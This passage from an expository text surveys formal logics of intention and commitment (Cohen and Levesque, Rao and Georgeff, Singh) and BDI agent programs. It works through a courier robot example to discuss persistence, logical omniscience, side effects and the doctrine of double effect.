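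Whether an agent has a persistent goal also depends on what happens later. Whether the courier has one at 2:00 depends partly on whether it still has the achievement goal at 2:05. If a technician wipes its memory at 2:03, it never had a persistent goal of delivering the medicine, even if it had seemed determined to deliver it.

The robot can therefore be wrong about its own commitments, as Creel points out. It might expect the next order to distract it when it will actually finish the delivery. Meyer and colleagues say that if agents always know their preferences, they also know their persistent goals and intentions. This inference works for achievement goals, which concern only the robot's present attitudes. For persistent goals, it also requires the robot to correctly foresee how its attitudes will change.

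### Reasons to give up

On the simplified definition, the courier robot may give up the delivery only if it believes it has succeeded or that success is impossible. If a doctor cancels the prescription at one minute past two, the robot has to keep the goal, because the medicine isn't in ward 3 and could still get there.

*Practical Reasoning* tells a story about a household robot called Willie with the same fault. Willie first fails to fetch a beer because it has decided to do something else, so its owner returns it to the manufacturer for lack of commitment. The improved Willie agrees to fetch a beer, hears the owner say "never mind", and brings it anyway.

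Cohen and Levesque's original definition has an escape clause that deals with the second Willie. It adds a condition ψ to the grounds for release:

PGoal d = AGoal d ∧ (AGoal d U (Bel d ∨ Bel G¬d ∨ ψ))

For the courier, ψ could be "the doctor has cancelled the prescription". Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but climbing was only a means of getting in, so the student can now drop the plan. This matches one of Bratman's own conditions for abandoning an intention, which is that the agent has given up the larger aim it served or no longer needs to pursue that aim.

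Meyer and colleagues leave ψ out of their version because it is hard to say anything general about a condition that could be anything. A more serious difficulty is that if ψ can be "something else seemed more interesting", then the first Willie was fully committed to fetching the beer. The clause is informative only if an engineer fixes ψ in advance, which requires foreseeing the good reasons for stopping.

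In the story's third episode, the manufacturer promises that Willie now handles commitments properly. Willie picks up the owner's last bottle of beer, smashes it and leaves. When asked why, it explains that it had to keep its commitment only until the goal was fulfilled or impossible, and that the goal is now impossible. A courier that threw the medicine down the lift shaft could make the same defence. The persistence clause restricts when the robot may drop the goal, but it doesn't forbid the robot from making the goal impossible.

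This definition of intention departs from Bratman, who argued that intention doesn't reduce to belief and desire, and Meyer and colleagues call the departure surprising. It departs less than Audi's or Davis's definition does, because it refers to a pattern of attitudes over time and not just to a belief and a desire at one moment. But the pattern leaves out what Bratman meant by resisting reconsideration. One courier might store its decision to deliver, while another recalculates everything each second and happens to get the same answer every time. Both have delivery as a persistent goal, but only the first has the kind of state Bratman described.

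### Little Nell

Drew McDermott posed a problem in 1982 that any theory of commitment has to solve. A rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell from mortal danger and is confident of success, so he believes she will be safe. But if she is going to be safe, there seems to be no need to rescue her, so he drops the intention, and she is no longer going to be safe.

The courier can reason in the same way. It intends to deliver the medicine and trusts its own abilities, so it believes that the medicine will arrive. This belief seems to remove its reason for going to the lift.

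Cohen and Levesque's definition blocks this step. The robot believes it will succeed (Bel F d), meaning that the medicine will be in ward 3 now or later. The belief that releases it from the goal is that the medicine is there already (Bel d). Since the robot also believes ¬d, it has to keep the goal. The definition makes confidence part of intending, because an agent that intends d must believe it will do something after which d is true, and so also believes F d.

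The definition is less successful at explaining why the robot's confidence that the medicine will arrive is no reason to stop. The obvious explanation is that the medicine will arrive only if the robot brings it. If the robot learned that a nurse was going to collect and deliver the medicine anyway, it would have a good reason to drop the task. Yet the robot believes F d in both situations, and under the definition this belief does not release it in either. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, considers a condition that would distinguish the two situations, under which an agent may drop an intention once it believes that the outcome would occur even if it took no costly action. A linear model needs extra machinery to express this condition, because a single line of events does not show what would have happened otherwise.

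In a branching model, the courier's belief trees still contain branches on which it stays in the pharmacy and the medicine never arrives. So the robot believes optional(F d) but doesn't believe inevitable(F d). Meyer and colleagues write the rescuer's mistake as a rule that an agent keeps its intention only until it believes success is an option, and they point out that this rule is not valid in Rao and Georgeff's logic. Trees have a real advantage here, since the logic doesn't make the agent drop its intention, but half of the problem remains because the logic doesn't yet make the agent keep it.

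### Intention as a separate operator

Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman more closely and made Intend a basic operator, like Bel and Goal. An agent intends φ if φ is true in all its intention-accessible worlds. The operator satisfies axioms K and D, so an agent's intentions are consistent with one another.

Every goal tree must have an intention tree that is a sub-world of it, just as every belief tree must have a goal tree that is a sub-world of it. Suppose a belief tree for the courier has three branches: take the lift now, take it in the morning, or never leave the pharmacy. The goal tree keeps the two branches on which the medicine arrives. When the robot decides to go now, the intention tree keeps only the first. The sub-world condition implies Intend α → Goal α for formulas α about options, so the robot intends an option only if that option is also among its goals.

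Cohen and Levesque's definition gives a test for intention, provided that one can already tell what the agent believes and prefers over time. Rao and Georgeff give no such test, since whoever builds the model chooses the intention trees. In return, they can vary how firmly an agent holds on to its intentions without changing what an intention is. They express each kind of commitment as a separate axiom:

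- Blind: Intend(inevitable F φ) → inevitable(Intend(inevitable F φ) U Bel φ)
- Single-minded: Intend(inevitable F φ) → inevitable(Intend(inevitable F φ) U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel(optional F φ)))
- Open-minded: Intend(inevitable F φ) → inevitable(Intend(inevitable F φ) U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Goal(optional F φ)))

In each formula, the agent intends φ to come about on every path, and it keeps that intention until the condition after U is true. A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes φ. A single-minded agent may also stop when it no longer believes φ is an option, and an open-minded agent may also stop when φ is no longer an option among its goals. The formulas are more reliable than the labels, because *Practical Reasoning* describes an open-minded agent as one that keeps an intention as long as it believes success is possible, which is nearly Rao and Georgeff's definition of a single-minded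 agent.

### The lift breaks down

At two o'clock the courier intends that the medicine reach ward 3 on every path. On its way to the lift, it receives a message. The table shows what each kind of commitment requires for four possible messages, assuming Rao and Georgeff's links between intentions, goals and beliefs. The last column gives Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal for comparison.

| Message | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Persistent goal |
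|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift is out of order until seven | keeps the intention and waits | keeps the intention and waits | keeps the intention and waits, if it still has the goal | keeps the goal |
| The lift is broken, and nobody knows whether repair is possible | can't accept the doubt | drops the intention | drops the intention | keeps the goal |
| The lift is beyond repair | can't accept the news | drops the intention | drops the intention | drops the goal |
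| The lift works, but the doctor has cancelled the prescription | keeps the intention | keeps the intention | drops the intention if it gives up the goal | keeps the goal, unless ψ covers cancellation |

The two theories give different results after the second message. When the robot is unsure whether anyone can repair the lift, some of its belief trees have no branch on which the medicine arrives. It therefore doesn't believe that delivery is an option, so a single-minded robot gives up. Cohen and Levesque require the robot to be sure of failure before it gives up, so it keeps its persistent goal. But because it no longer believes that it will succeed, it no longer intends to deliver the medicine on their definition, although it is still committed to the goal. This seems a fair description of someone who waits by a broken lift and hopes an engineer will come.

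The blind robot's behaviour follows from combining two sets of axioms. An agent that intends delivery on every path also intends that delivery be an option, so it has the goal that delivery be an option, and therefore believes that it is one. As long as the blind robot keeps its intention, it can't believe that the lift is beyond repair. Rao and Georgeff accept this, and describe a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. In the same paper, they apply commitment only to intentions because an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since an agent that rejects beliefs because they conflict with its intentions seems to have a good deal of control over its beliefs.

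Rao and Georgeff also propose an axiom that an agent may not hold an intention forever. The blindly committed robot must then drop its intention eventually, but only once it believes that the medicine is in ward 3. Meyer and colleagues report the general result that a blindly committed agent which intends to obtain φ will inevitably come to believe φ. If the lift is beyond repair, that belief is false, so the robot can satisfy all these axioms only by deceiving itself.

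The last message shows the problem with single-minded commitment. A single-minded robot must keep its intention to deliver the dose while it believes that delivery is possible. Intending an option implies having it as a goal, so the robot can't give up the goal either, and it brings a dose that nobody wants. Open-minded commitment is the only one of the three that lets a hospital change its mind. But it only prevents the robot from forgetting its intention, since any change in the robot's goals is enough to end it.

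### Criticisms of the persistent goal

Munindar Singh has criticised Cohen and Levesque's theory in two ways. In his 1991 paper, he argues that their agents are too persistent. Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants to be in the history books as a pioneer, but then realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. He hasn't reached Mars, getting there isn't impossible, and he would still like to be famous. The clause about superseding reasons therefore doesn't let him drop the intention if its condition, ψ, covers only his reason for adopting it. One could widen ψ to include unpleasant training, but then it begins to cover every drawback that Joe might object to.

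Singh argues that the natural repair, letting an agent drop an intention when it is no longer worth pursuing, makes intention redundant. An agent that keeps an intention exactly as long as it has positive expected utility must check the utility at every moment, and it then has no use for intentions because it could simply do whatever is best. The reductionist's earlier explanation of why the robot doesn't keep reconsidering has a similar problem if the robot has to estimate at every step whether thinking again is worthwhile. Such schemes assume, as *Practical Reasoning* states, that deciding whether to reconsider takes much less computation than reconsidering.

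Singh's own proposal treats commitment as a matter of degree. When the agent adopts an intention, it sets a level of commitment equal to the utility it expects from success. It then reconsiders only after it has spent clearly more effort than that, or has run out of easy and safe things to try. If the courier robot values the delivery at 10 units of effort, it can call the lift again, wait, and ask a technician for help, and it needn't think about giving up until it has spent more than 10 units on these attempts. It follows that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. The proposal gives the robot a reason to persist without constant calculation, but the commitment level reflects what the robot knew at the start. If the prescription is cancelled, the robot has spent no extra effort, so the commitment level alone gives it no reason to reconsider.

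Singh's later critique, which Creel reports in detail, concerns the logic itself. Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem with three premises about an agent and an outcome p:

1. The agent has p as a persistent goal.
2. Whenever the agent believes p, p is true.
3. The agent won't come to believe that p is impossible before it drops the goal.

They conclude that p will happen. Their proof assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop this one. It may do so only if it believes that p is true or impossible, and the third premise rules out the belief that p is impossible. So the agent comes to believe p, and by the second premise p is true.

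Singh's counterexample takes p to be that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh could have this as a persistent goal, recognise reliably whether it has happened, and never conclude that it won't. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, although neither man has tried to get him there. The theorem wrongly assumes that no agent persists forever. An ordinary courier robot could wait forever beside a broken lift because it is never certain that repair is impossible, but the assumption excludes it from the models. Rao and Georgeff's result about blind commitment relies on the same assumption. However, they don't assume that the agent's beliefs about φ are correct, so their agent may end up with a false belief.

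Singh identifies two omissions: a proper ban on endless procrastination, and a fairness assumption that an agent eventually succeeds if it tries often enough. Creel replaces the original assumption with more limited ones.

Repeated actions cause another difficulty. Cohen and Levesque define an intention to perform an action as a persistent goal of having just done it, and an agent can have a persistent goal only for something it believes false. A courier robot that has just pressed the lift button believes that it has just pressed it, so it can't intend to press it again. Creel tries to fix this by including the expected result in the intention. The robot intends to press the button so that the doors open, and since they haven't opened yet, it can intend this. Creel admits that this moves the problem to repeated results, but argues that the steps of a sensible plan can always have different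 results. That is plausible for a courier that counts its deliveries, since delivering the second dose is then a different result from delivering the first.

Singh also showed that, under the theory, an agent can't hold several intentions at once if it doesn't know which it will complete first. Creel answers this with a weaker kind of intention, for agents that haven't yet settled on an exact plan. Creel also responds to all these faults by citing the theory's practical record. Nick Jennings used it in industrial robotics, and Milind Tambe used it in STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of artificial agents. These uses support the theory as a guide for designers, but a useful specification can still have theorems that are false of agents nobody has built.

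Other researchers have changed how intention relates to the agent's actions. Sadek and Bretier point out that an agent may intend an outcome that someone else completes, as when the courier hands the medicine to a nurse who takes it into the ward. They therefore require only that the agent prefer to do something after which the outcome eventually follows. They also discuss a stronger definition, under which the agent is ready to use every means it believes would work. Herzig and Longin object that this could commit a traveller to stealing a car during a train strike. Lorini and Herzig add attempts to the logic. An intention to call the lift leads the robot to try to call it, and the attempt succeeds if the robot is able to make the call.

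None of these changes explains how intentions become more specific, which Meyer and colleagues identify as the main omission. In Bratman's theory, people begin with a rough plan and fill it in. Someone decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring, later chooses a weekend and decides to go by train, and later still decides to catch the seven o'clock train and take the metro to the station. Each choice serves the one before it and narrows what is left to decide. Cohen and Levesque's definition requires the courier robot to believe that some action of its own will get the medicine to ward 3, but it doesn't describe how the robot moves from that belief to an intention to take the lift at two, or why dropping the delivery should also end that intention.

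Rao and Georgeff's trees offer part of an answer. Their 1991 paper allows events that span several moments and that an agent can break down into smaller steps, and each new decision can cut further branches from the intention trees. But a smaller tree records only which futures remain, not that the robot chose the lift to make the delivery, so it can't show which choices the robot should reopen when the lift breaks down. Meyer and colleagues suggest dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what agents know and believe, as a possible way to add refinement.

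## Unwanted consequences: logical omniscience and side effects

The courier robot intends to deliver the medicine and believes that the lift will wake the patients. Most people would say this doesn't mean it intends to wake them, but a logic that treats intention as a normal modal operator can easily imply that it does. The cause is a property that such an operator has whether it stands for belief, goals or intention.

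Suppose that φ logically entails ψ, so that ψ is true in every world where φ is true. Suppose also that the robot believes φ. Then:

1. φ is true in every world accessible for belief, by the truth condition for Bel.
2. ψ is true in all of those worlds too, because φ entails it.
3. So the robot believes ψ, by the truth condition again.

Logicians call this property closure under logical consequence. The argument uses nothing specific to belief, so replacing Bel with Intend shows that the robot also intends whatever its intentions entail.

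### The robot that can factor any number

For belief and knowledge, closure leads to logical omniscience. An agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, and also every theorem of the logic, since a theorem is true in all worlds. *Practical Reasoning* lists belief in every theorem as one of the standard rules of belief logic.

Suppose the robot reads the number 8,051 on a crate. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, and 8,051 is 83 times 97. So in every world where the number on the crate is 8,051, it is also the product of 83 and 97, and the robot therefore knows that it is. The robot could quickly factor a number this small, but the same argument applies to a 617-digit number of the kind used in RSA encryption, whose security depends on nobody having a practical way to find the factors. According to the logic, anyone who has read such a number knows its factors.

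One response is to keep the operator but read "Know φ" as meaning that the robot's information settles whether φ is true. This reading is useful for proving limits on what the robot can know, because if an ideal reasoner couldn't tell the door's colour from the robot's information, the robot can't either. But it doesn't help with encryption, which depends on nobody being able to extract an answer that the information settles.

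The other response is to change the semantics. The table gives four ways of doing this.

| Repair | The robot believes φ if | Must it believe the factorisation? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | φ is true in all accessible worlds and is on a list of sentences the robot is aware of | no, if the factorisation is not on the list | someone has to supply the list |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in all accessible worlds, some of which break the laws of logic or arithmetic | no, if 8,051 is prime in one of those worlds | "and", "not" and "if" lose their usual truth conditions in those worlds |
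| Neighbourhood semantics | the worlds where φ is true form one of the sets listed for the robot | yes | believing "φ and ψ" no longer guarantees believing φ, and believing φ and ψ separately no longer guarantees believing both together |
| Belief base | φ is in a stored list, or follows from it by a limited set of rules | no, unless the rules can find it | two sentences that mean the same can receive different treatment |

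Neighbourhood semantics doesn't help with the crate at all. "The number is 8,051" and "the number is 83 times 97" are true in exactly the same worlds, so whichever sets the model lists, the robot believes both sentences or neither. (This is a stricter version than the one described earlier for desires, where it was enough for φ to hold throughout one of the sets.)

Awareness helps with logical omniscience only if the list of sentences the robot is aware of is fairly arbitrary. A natural systematic rule is that the robot is aware of every sentence it has the vocabulary for. This explains why it has no beliefs about a ward it has never heard of. But a robot that has the digits and a multiplication sign also has the vocabulary for the factorisation, so it is omniscient about arithmetic again.

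Impossible worlds have a similar difficulty. If all inconsistent worlds are allowed, the robot can believe any collection of sentences, and the logic no longer has any principles of belief. Requiring every accessible world to respect each obvious step of reasoning brings omniscience back, because a long proof is a chain of such steps, and a world that respects each step respects the whole proof. To prevent this, the theory has to limit how many steps the robot takes.

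A belief base with limited rules does this directly, so it is the most natural choice for describing a program. Munindar Singh and Nicholas Asher took a related approach in 1993. As Creel notes, they avoided logical omniscience by basing their logic of belief and intention on Discourse Representation Theory instead of possible worlds. Discourse Representation Theory is a linguistic theory of how people represent the information in a text.

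For many purposes, logical omniscience is an acceptable idealisation of belief, because a robot with more computing time gets closer to it. Closure for intention can't be defended in the same way, because a cleverer robot foresees more of the consequences of its deliveries but doesn't intend more of them.

### The dentist

In the standard example, a dental patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. *Practical Reasoning* calls this the side effect or package deal problem.

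Bratman's account of intention explains why the dentist's patient does not intend the pain. An agent looks for ways to carry out its intentions, rejects options that conflict with them, and tends to try again when it fails. The patient doesn't plan how to bring about the pain, can accept an anaesthetic without abandoning any intention, and doesn't seek pain again if the filling is painless.

The problem has two forms, which need different solutions. The agent may merely believe that the consequence will follow, as with the pain, or the consequence may follow logically. Suppose that the pharmacy has only one dose left, and the robot intends that dose to be in ward 3. It follows that the pharmacy has none, which is bad if another ward needs a dose later. The robot doesn't want an empty pharmacy any more than it wants noise, but the pharmacy is empty in every possible world where the last dose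 is in ward 3.

Meyer and colleagues state the unwanted principle for believed consequences as

Bel(φ → ψ) → (Intend φ → Intend ψ)

and point out that it is invalid on Cohen and Levesque's definition. This is true, but it is a much weaker result than it looks. On that definition, an agent that intends φ believes that φ is false now. "If φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false, so the agent also believes φ → ψ, for any ψ at all. If the principle were valid, an agent with a single intention would intend everything, including contradictions. Almost any theory would avoid that.

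The formula φ → ψ concerns only the present moment, but the patient has the stronger belief that whenever the dentist fills the tooth, it hurts. The definition should therefore be tested against the courier's corresponding belief, Bel G(d → w), that whenever the medicine is in ward 3, the patients are awake.

### How waking the patients becomes a goal

Suppose that the medicine is urgent, and consider only what happens tonight, since the patients will wake up in the morning anyway. The robot has delivery as an achievement goal, and it believes that the patients are asleep. Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint, Bel φ → Pref φ, then gives the following derivation:

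1. Pref F d, because delivery is an achievement goal
2. Bel G(d → w), because the robot knows about the lift
3. Pref G(d → w), from line 2 by realism
4. Pref F w, from lines 1 and 3, because every preferred world has a moment when d is true, and w is true at that moment too
5. Bel ¬w, because the monitor shows that the patients are asleep
6. AGoal w, from lines 4 and 5

Waking the patients is now an achievement goal of the robot. The derivation doesn't require the patients to stay awake after the delivery, because the weaker belief that F d → F w would also lead to line 4.

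On the simplified definition, the robot intends w if it has w as an achievement goal, keeps that goal until it believes w is achieved or impossible, and believes that some action of its own will be followed by w. On an ordinary night, it meets all three conditions. At moment 0 the robot is in the pharmacy, has w as an achievement goal, and believes that if it rides the lift, which it is about to do, the patients will be awake afterwards. At moment 1 it is in the lift, and the monitor shows that they are awake, so the robot has kept the goal until it believed the goal was achieved. It therefore intends to wake the patients.

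Cohen and Levesque's stricter original definition also excludes outcomes the agent reaches by accident. Creel reports an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man who plans to kill his uncle is so upset while driving to do it that he hits somebody on the road, who turns out to be the uncle. But the definition doesn't exclude the noise of the lift, because the robot expects it before getting in.

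The robot avoids having this intention only if it changes its mind about the lift. Suppose it learns on the way that technicians have silenced the motor. It still prefers F d, but it no longer believes that delivery will wake anyone, so it can drop the goal w without believing that w is true or impossible. In that case w was never a persistent goal, and the robot never intended it. Whether the robot, on leaving the pharmacy, intends to wake the patients therefore depends on what it later learns about the motor.

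The results for the dentist's patient are equally odd. She intends the pain if she expects the filling to hurt and never learns otherwise, but not if her tooth already hurts when she sits down, because an agent can't have an achievement goal that she believes is already true.

In their abstract, Cohen and Levesque claim to show how agents "can avoid intending all the foreseen side-effects" of what they intend. The claim is literally true, since a robot that might hear about the silenced motor can avoid the intention, but it falls well short of showing that side effects are unintended. Creel accepts that the theory frees agents from intending every expected side effect, but "for the wrong reasons", and reports that a trace of the problem remains in both the original theory and Creel's revision of it. Creel credits the point to a 1996 article by Orilia. The right reason would be that the robot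 has no interest in whether the patients wake, and nothing in the definition represents this lack of interest.

### Three ways to block the inference

The derivation fails at line 3 if beliefs don't automatically become preferences. Rao and Georgeff take this approach and illustrate it with a tooth filling. In their model, the agent believes that pain inevitably accompanies the filling. As with the robot that believes the door is green but has no goal about it, the agent may have an extra goal tree that lies inside no belief tree and has its own intention tree inside it. If the filling is painless in that extra goal tree, then the filling occurs in all the intention trees but pain doesn't, so the agent intends only the filling.

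For the courier, the extra tree is one in which the lift is silent, so the robot doesn't intend that the patients wake. It doesn't intend that they stay asleep either, because it must also have an intention tree inside each belief tree, and the lift is noisy in those. It seems right that the robot neither tries to wake the patients nor tries to avoid waking them.

However, the axioms permit the extra tree without requiring it. If a modeller leaves it out, the modelled robot intends to wake the patients, and the logic doesn't determine which model fits a given robot. Rao and Georgeff's Intend is also still a normal operator, so it is closed under logical consequence. Their solution therefore can't help with the pharmacy's last dose. No tree can have the only dose both in ward 3 and in the pharmacy, so a robot that intends to bring it to ward 3 must also intend to leave the pharmacy without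 one.

Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack (1993) reject normal operators for intention in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, noting that every other recent formalisation of intention and belief had used them. They represent the agent's cognitive state more directly, and they argue that the result is much simpler and captures properties of intention that earlier work had missed. If the robot's intentions are separate items in the model, the model can include the delivery without including the noise or the empty pharmacy. As with a belief base, the theorist then has to decide which connections between the items to restore.

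Su and colleagues, whose work Meyer and colleagues describe, keep possible worlds but give preference a neighbourhood semantics. They call the requirement that agents need not intend what they believe will follow the Side-Effect-Free Principle. Their logic satisfies it, and still prevents an agent from preferring ¬φ while believing φ. The price is the axiom of monotony:

Pref(φ ∧ ψ) → (Pref φ ∧ Pref ψ)

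Suppose a nurse orders the robot to bring the medicine and the patient's chart, and the robot adopts this as its preference. Without monotony, it doesn't follow that the robot prefers to bring the medicine, which is a serious drawback for anyone who gives orders that combine several requests.

The dentist example alone does not seem to justify giving up monotony. Weak realism, which requires at least one preferred world to fit the agent's beliefs, also prevents an agent from preferring ¬φ while believing φ. It keeps monotony and allows a preferred world with a silent lift.

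For logical consequences, however, some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. "The only dose is in ward 3" is equivalent to "the only dose is in ward 3 and the pharmacy has none". An agent that prefers the first sentence therefore prefers the second, as long as the logic treats equivalent sentences alike. By monotony, an agent that prefers a conjunction also prefers each part, so this agent prefers that the pharmacy have none. A logic can avoid this result only by giving up monotony, as a neighbourhood semantics can, or by distinguishing between equivalent sentences, as a stored list of sentences can. The list seems the better choice for a robot, because the designer can add a rule that splits orders at "and" without adding one that looks for equivalent sentences.

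Philosophers who don't use modal logic have also found these cases hard. In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) starts from side effects that an agent knows about but apparently doesn't intend, and argues that intention relates an agent to an action and an alternative. On this view, one could say that the courier intends to take the noisy lift rather than leave the medicine in the pharmacy, but does not intend to take the noisy lift rather than a silent one. None of the operators discussed so far takes an alternative as an argument.

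### Double effect

The difference between intending harm and foreseeing it matters most in the doctrine of double effect, a principle from moral philosophy about actions that have both a good and a bad effect. Applied to the courier's ride in the lift, its usual conditions are:

1. Riding the lift is permissible in itself, apart from its effects.
2. The robot intends the good effect and not the bad one: Intend d ∧ ¬Intend w.
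3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

Whether the second condition is met depends on the logic of Intend. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a robot that is sure about the noise intends to wake the patients on an ordinary night, so it may not use the lift, however urgent the medicine is. The doctrine then forbids almost every harm that an agent confidently foresees, although it is meant to permit some of them. With Rao and Georgeff's operator, the result depends on whether the modeller has included an intention tree in which the lift is silent. A modeller could excuse almost anyone this way, for example by giving a bomber an intention tree in which the bomb explodes and nobody is hurt. Only the fourth condition would then count against the bomber.

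To meet the third condition, a logic needs to record which events cause which, or which step of the robot's plan serves which other step. None of these operators does this. In a different hospital, where the lift is silent but the door of ward 3 opens only from the inside, the robot has to wake a patient to get in. Waking someone is then a means to the delivery, whereas in the original hospital it is a side effect. Yet in both hospitals the robot believes G(d → w), and the patients wake before the medicine arrives.

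Criminal lawyers draw the same distinctions, and Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses the law as the basis for definitions that could apply to software. A person directly intends both his aim and the means he uses to pursue it. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official despite this further purpose.

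The law treats side effects under the heading of oblique intent. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton quotes a 1993 definition from the Law Commission, the body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, under which a person acts intentionally with respect to a result that is not his purpose if he knows it would occur in the ordinary course of events were he to succeed. In the notation used here, this is roughly

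Intend d ∧ ¬Intend w ∧ Bel(F d → F w)

An agent can obliquely intend a result without expecting to succeed. A bomber whose device works one time in ten still obliquely intends the deaths, because he expects them if it works. Ashton also reports a proposed exception for agents whose purpose is to avoid the result. It is meant to protect a father who throws his child out of a burning house to save the child from dying in the fire, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury.

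Oblique intent is close to the inference from intending something to intending its believed consequences, which logicians have worked to keep out of Intend. English courts can treat oblique intent as sufficient even for murder. An attitude that extends to believed consequences is therefore useful for deciding who is to blame, but one that excludes them is useful for predicting what the robot will plan for and whether it will try again. A formal language can include both attitudes if it gives each its own operator.

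### What a goal formula leaves open

Ashton expects algorithms to commit what would be crimes more often as side effects than as aims, because they can pursue a single outcome with very little common sense. The formula F d easily allows such side effects, since it is true of every run in which the medicine arrives, even if the delivery wakes the patients. Settling whether the robot "intends" w doesn't change this. If Intend is closed under believed consequences, the engineer can derive that the robot intends to wake the patients, and otherwise she can't, but the robot that takes the lift satisfies its specification either way.

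She has to mention w if she wants it to affect what counts as success. Adding G ¬w is too strong, since the lift is the only way up and no run tonight satisfies both F d and G ¬w. A more sensible rule is that the robot may disturb sleeping patients only if the delivery is urgent. Let "lift" mean that the robot is riding in the lift. A first attempt might be

G(lift ∧ ¬urgent → w)

meaning that whenever the robot is in the lift on a delivery that isn't urgent, the patients are awake. This rule fails completely, because the lift wakes them. In the run described earlier, the patients are asleep at moment 0 and awake at moment 1, when the robot is in the lift, so the run satisfies the rule. The engineer needs a formula about the moment before the ride:

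G(¬w ∧ ¬urgent → X ¬lift)

If the patients are asleep and the delivery isn't urgent, the robot is not in the lift at the next moment. Together with F d, this makes the robot wait until the patients are awake before it makes a non-urgent delivery, but lets it make an urgent one at once. It doesn't require the robot to hurry, since F d sets no deadline.

The engineer can write this rule because she already knows about the noise. A formula can exclude a side effect only if its author has thought of it and has a symbol for it. Even with both formulas in force, the robot may occupy the lift while a resuscitation team on the ground floor needs it.

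## Plans, agent programs and the revision of intentions

The formula F d defines success for the courier robot, but the robot still needs a plan to decide what to do first. In Bratman's theory, a plan is a partial and hierarchical structure of intended actions. It is partial because it leaves some details for later, and hierarchical because some of its parts serve others. For example, the robot calls the lift to get upstairs, and it goes upstairs to deliver the medicine.

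The logics of intention represent little of this structure, but programmers have built it into software since the 1980s. Their programs, called BDI (belief, desire and intention) programs, store beliefs, goals and plans as separate items of data.

### A plan rule

AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is one of the best-known languages for writing BDI programs. The programmer supplies plan rules in advance, and the robot chooses among them as it runs. A rule for the courier might look like this:

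```
+!in(medicine, ward3) : at(pharmacy) & not broken(lift)
    <- pick_up(medicine); !go_up; drive_to(ward3); hand_over(medicine).
```

It has three parts:

- The trigger is everything before the colon. The plus sign means that something is new, and the exclamation mark means that it is a goal. The rule becomes relevant when the robot acquires the goal of getting the medicine to ward 3.
- The context comes between the colon and the arrow. The robot may use the rule only if it has a stored belief that it is in the pharmacy and no stored belief that the lift is broken.
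- The body follows the arrow and lists the steps. Three of them are actions, which the robot's control software carries out. The step !go_up is a subgoal, and the rule leaves open how to achieve it.

Other rules fill that gap. Suppose the programmer writes two rules for go_up with the same body, "call_lift; ride_lift". The context of one is that the delivery is urgent, and that of the other is that the patients are awake. If neither context holds, a third rule makes the robot wait and try again. With these rules, the programmer tries to enforce the earlier requirement that the robot disturb sleeping patients only for urgent deliveries.

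Each plan has its own trigger and context, so a programmer can usually add one without changing the others. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulation, the time to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

### Running the rules

An interpreter is a program that runs these rules. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes it as repeating four steps: it collects new events, updates the beliefs, selects plans in response to the events, and executes one step of an intention. The table follows the courier after an urgent order arrives at two o'clock, while the patients are asleep.

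| Cycle | New events | Change in beliefs | Plan selected | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an urgent order for ward 3 | adds "urgent" | the delivery plan, as a new intention | pick_up(medicine) |
| 2 | the gripper detects a load | adds "holding(medicine)" | none | !go_up, which creates a new event |
| 3 | the subgoal go_up | none | the plan for urgent deliveries, on top of the delivery plan | call_lift |
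| 4 | the lift doors open | adds "open(lift)" | none | ride_lift |

An order from outside starts a new intention, whereas a subgoal adds a plan to an existing one. Each intention is therefore a stack of plans, with the most specific plan on top. If the lift breaks down in cycle 4, the interpreter can discard the top plan and look for another way to get upstairs, because the delivery plan is still underneath. If the doctor cancels the order, the program can discard the whole stack, including the plan to use the lift. Unlike these stacks, Rao and Georgeff's intention trees do not record which step serves which.

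### Reading a goal from the program

For programs of this kind, it is easy to define what makes an ascription true. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use these definitions:

- The agent believes f if f follows from its stored beliefs by the inference rules of the programming language.
- The agent has the goal f if f is in its stored set of goals.
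- The agent intends f if f is in that set and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it.

An engineer can check which goals the robot has by printing its list of goals. If the list contains "in(medicine, ward3)" and nothing about green doors, the robot has the goal of getting medicine to ward 3 and no goal about green doors, even if both goals would have produced the same behaviour on every run so far. Under the same definitions, the robot does not intend side effects that are missing from its set of goals, such as "the patients are awake" and "the pharmacy has no medicine", however confidently it expects them.

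De Silva and colleagues distinguish declarative goals, which describe a state to bring about, from procedural goals, which commit the agent to performing some actions. Suppose a nurse carries the medicine upstairs while the robot is waiting for the lift. A robot with a declarative goal drops the goal once it believes that the medicine is in ward 3. A robot with a procedural goal may go up anyway, because procedural goals generally don't depend on the robot's beliefs in this way. In a procedural language, "in(medicine, ward3)" works more like the name of a routine than like the formula d. Most languages directly support only one of the two kinds, and those derived from AgentSpeak tend to be procedural.

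The name "ward3" also depends on the rest of the program to connect it to the real ward. The code behind drive_to(ward3) might be a trained network, and if it finds the ward by looking for a green door, the robot can go to the wrong place even though its list of goals looks correct.

### How much of the logic survives

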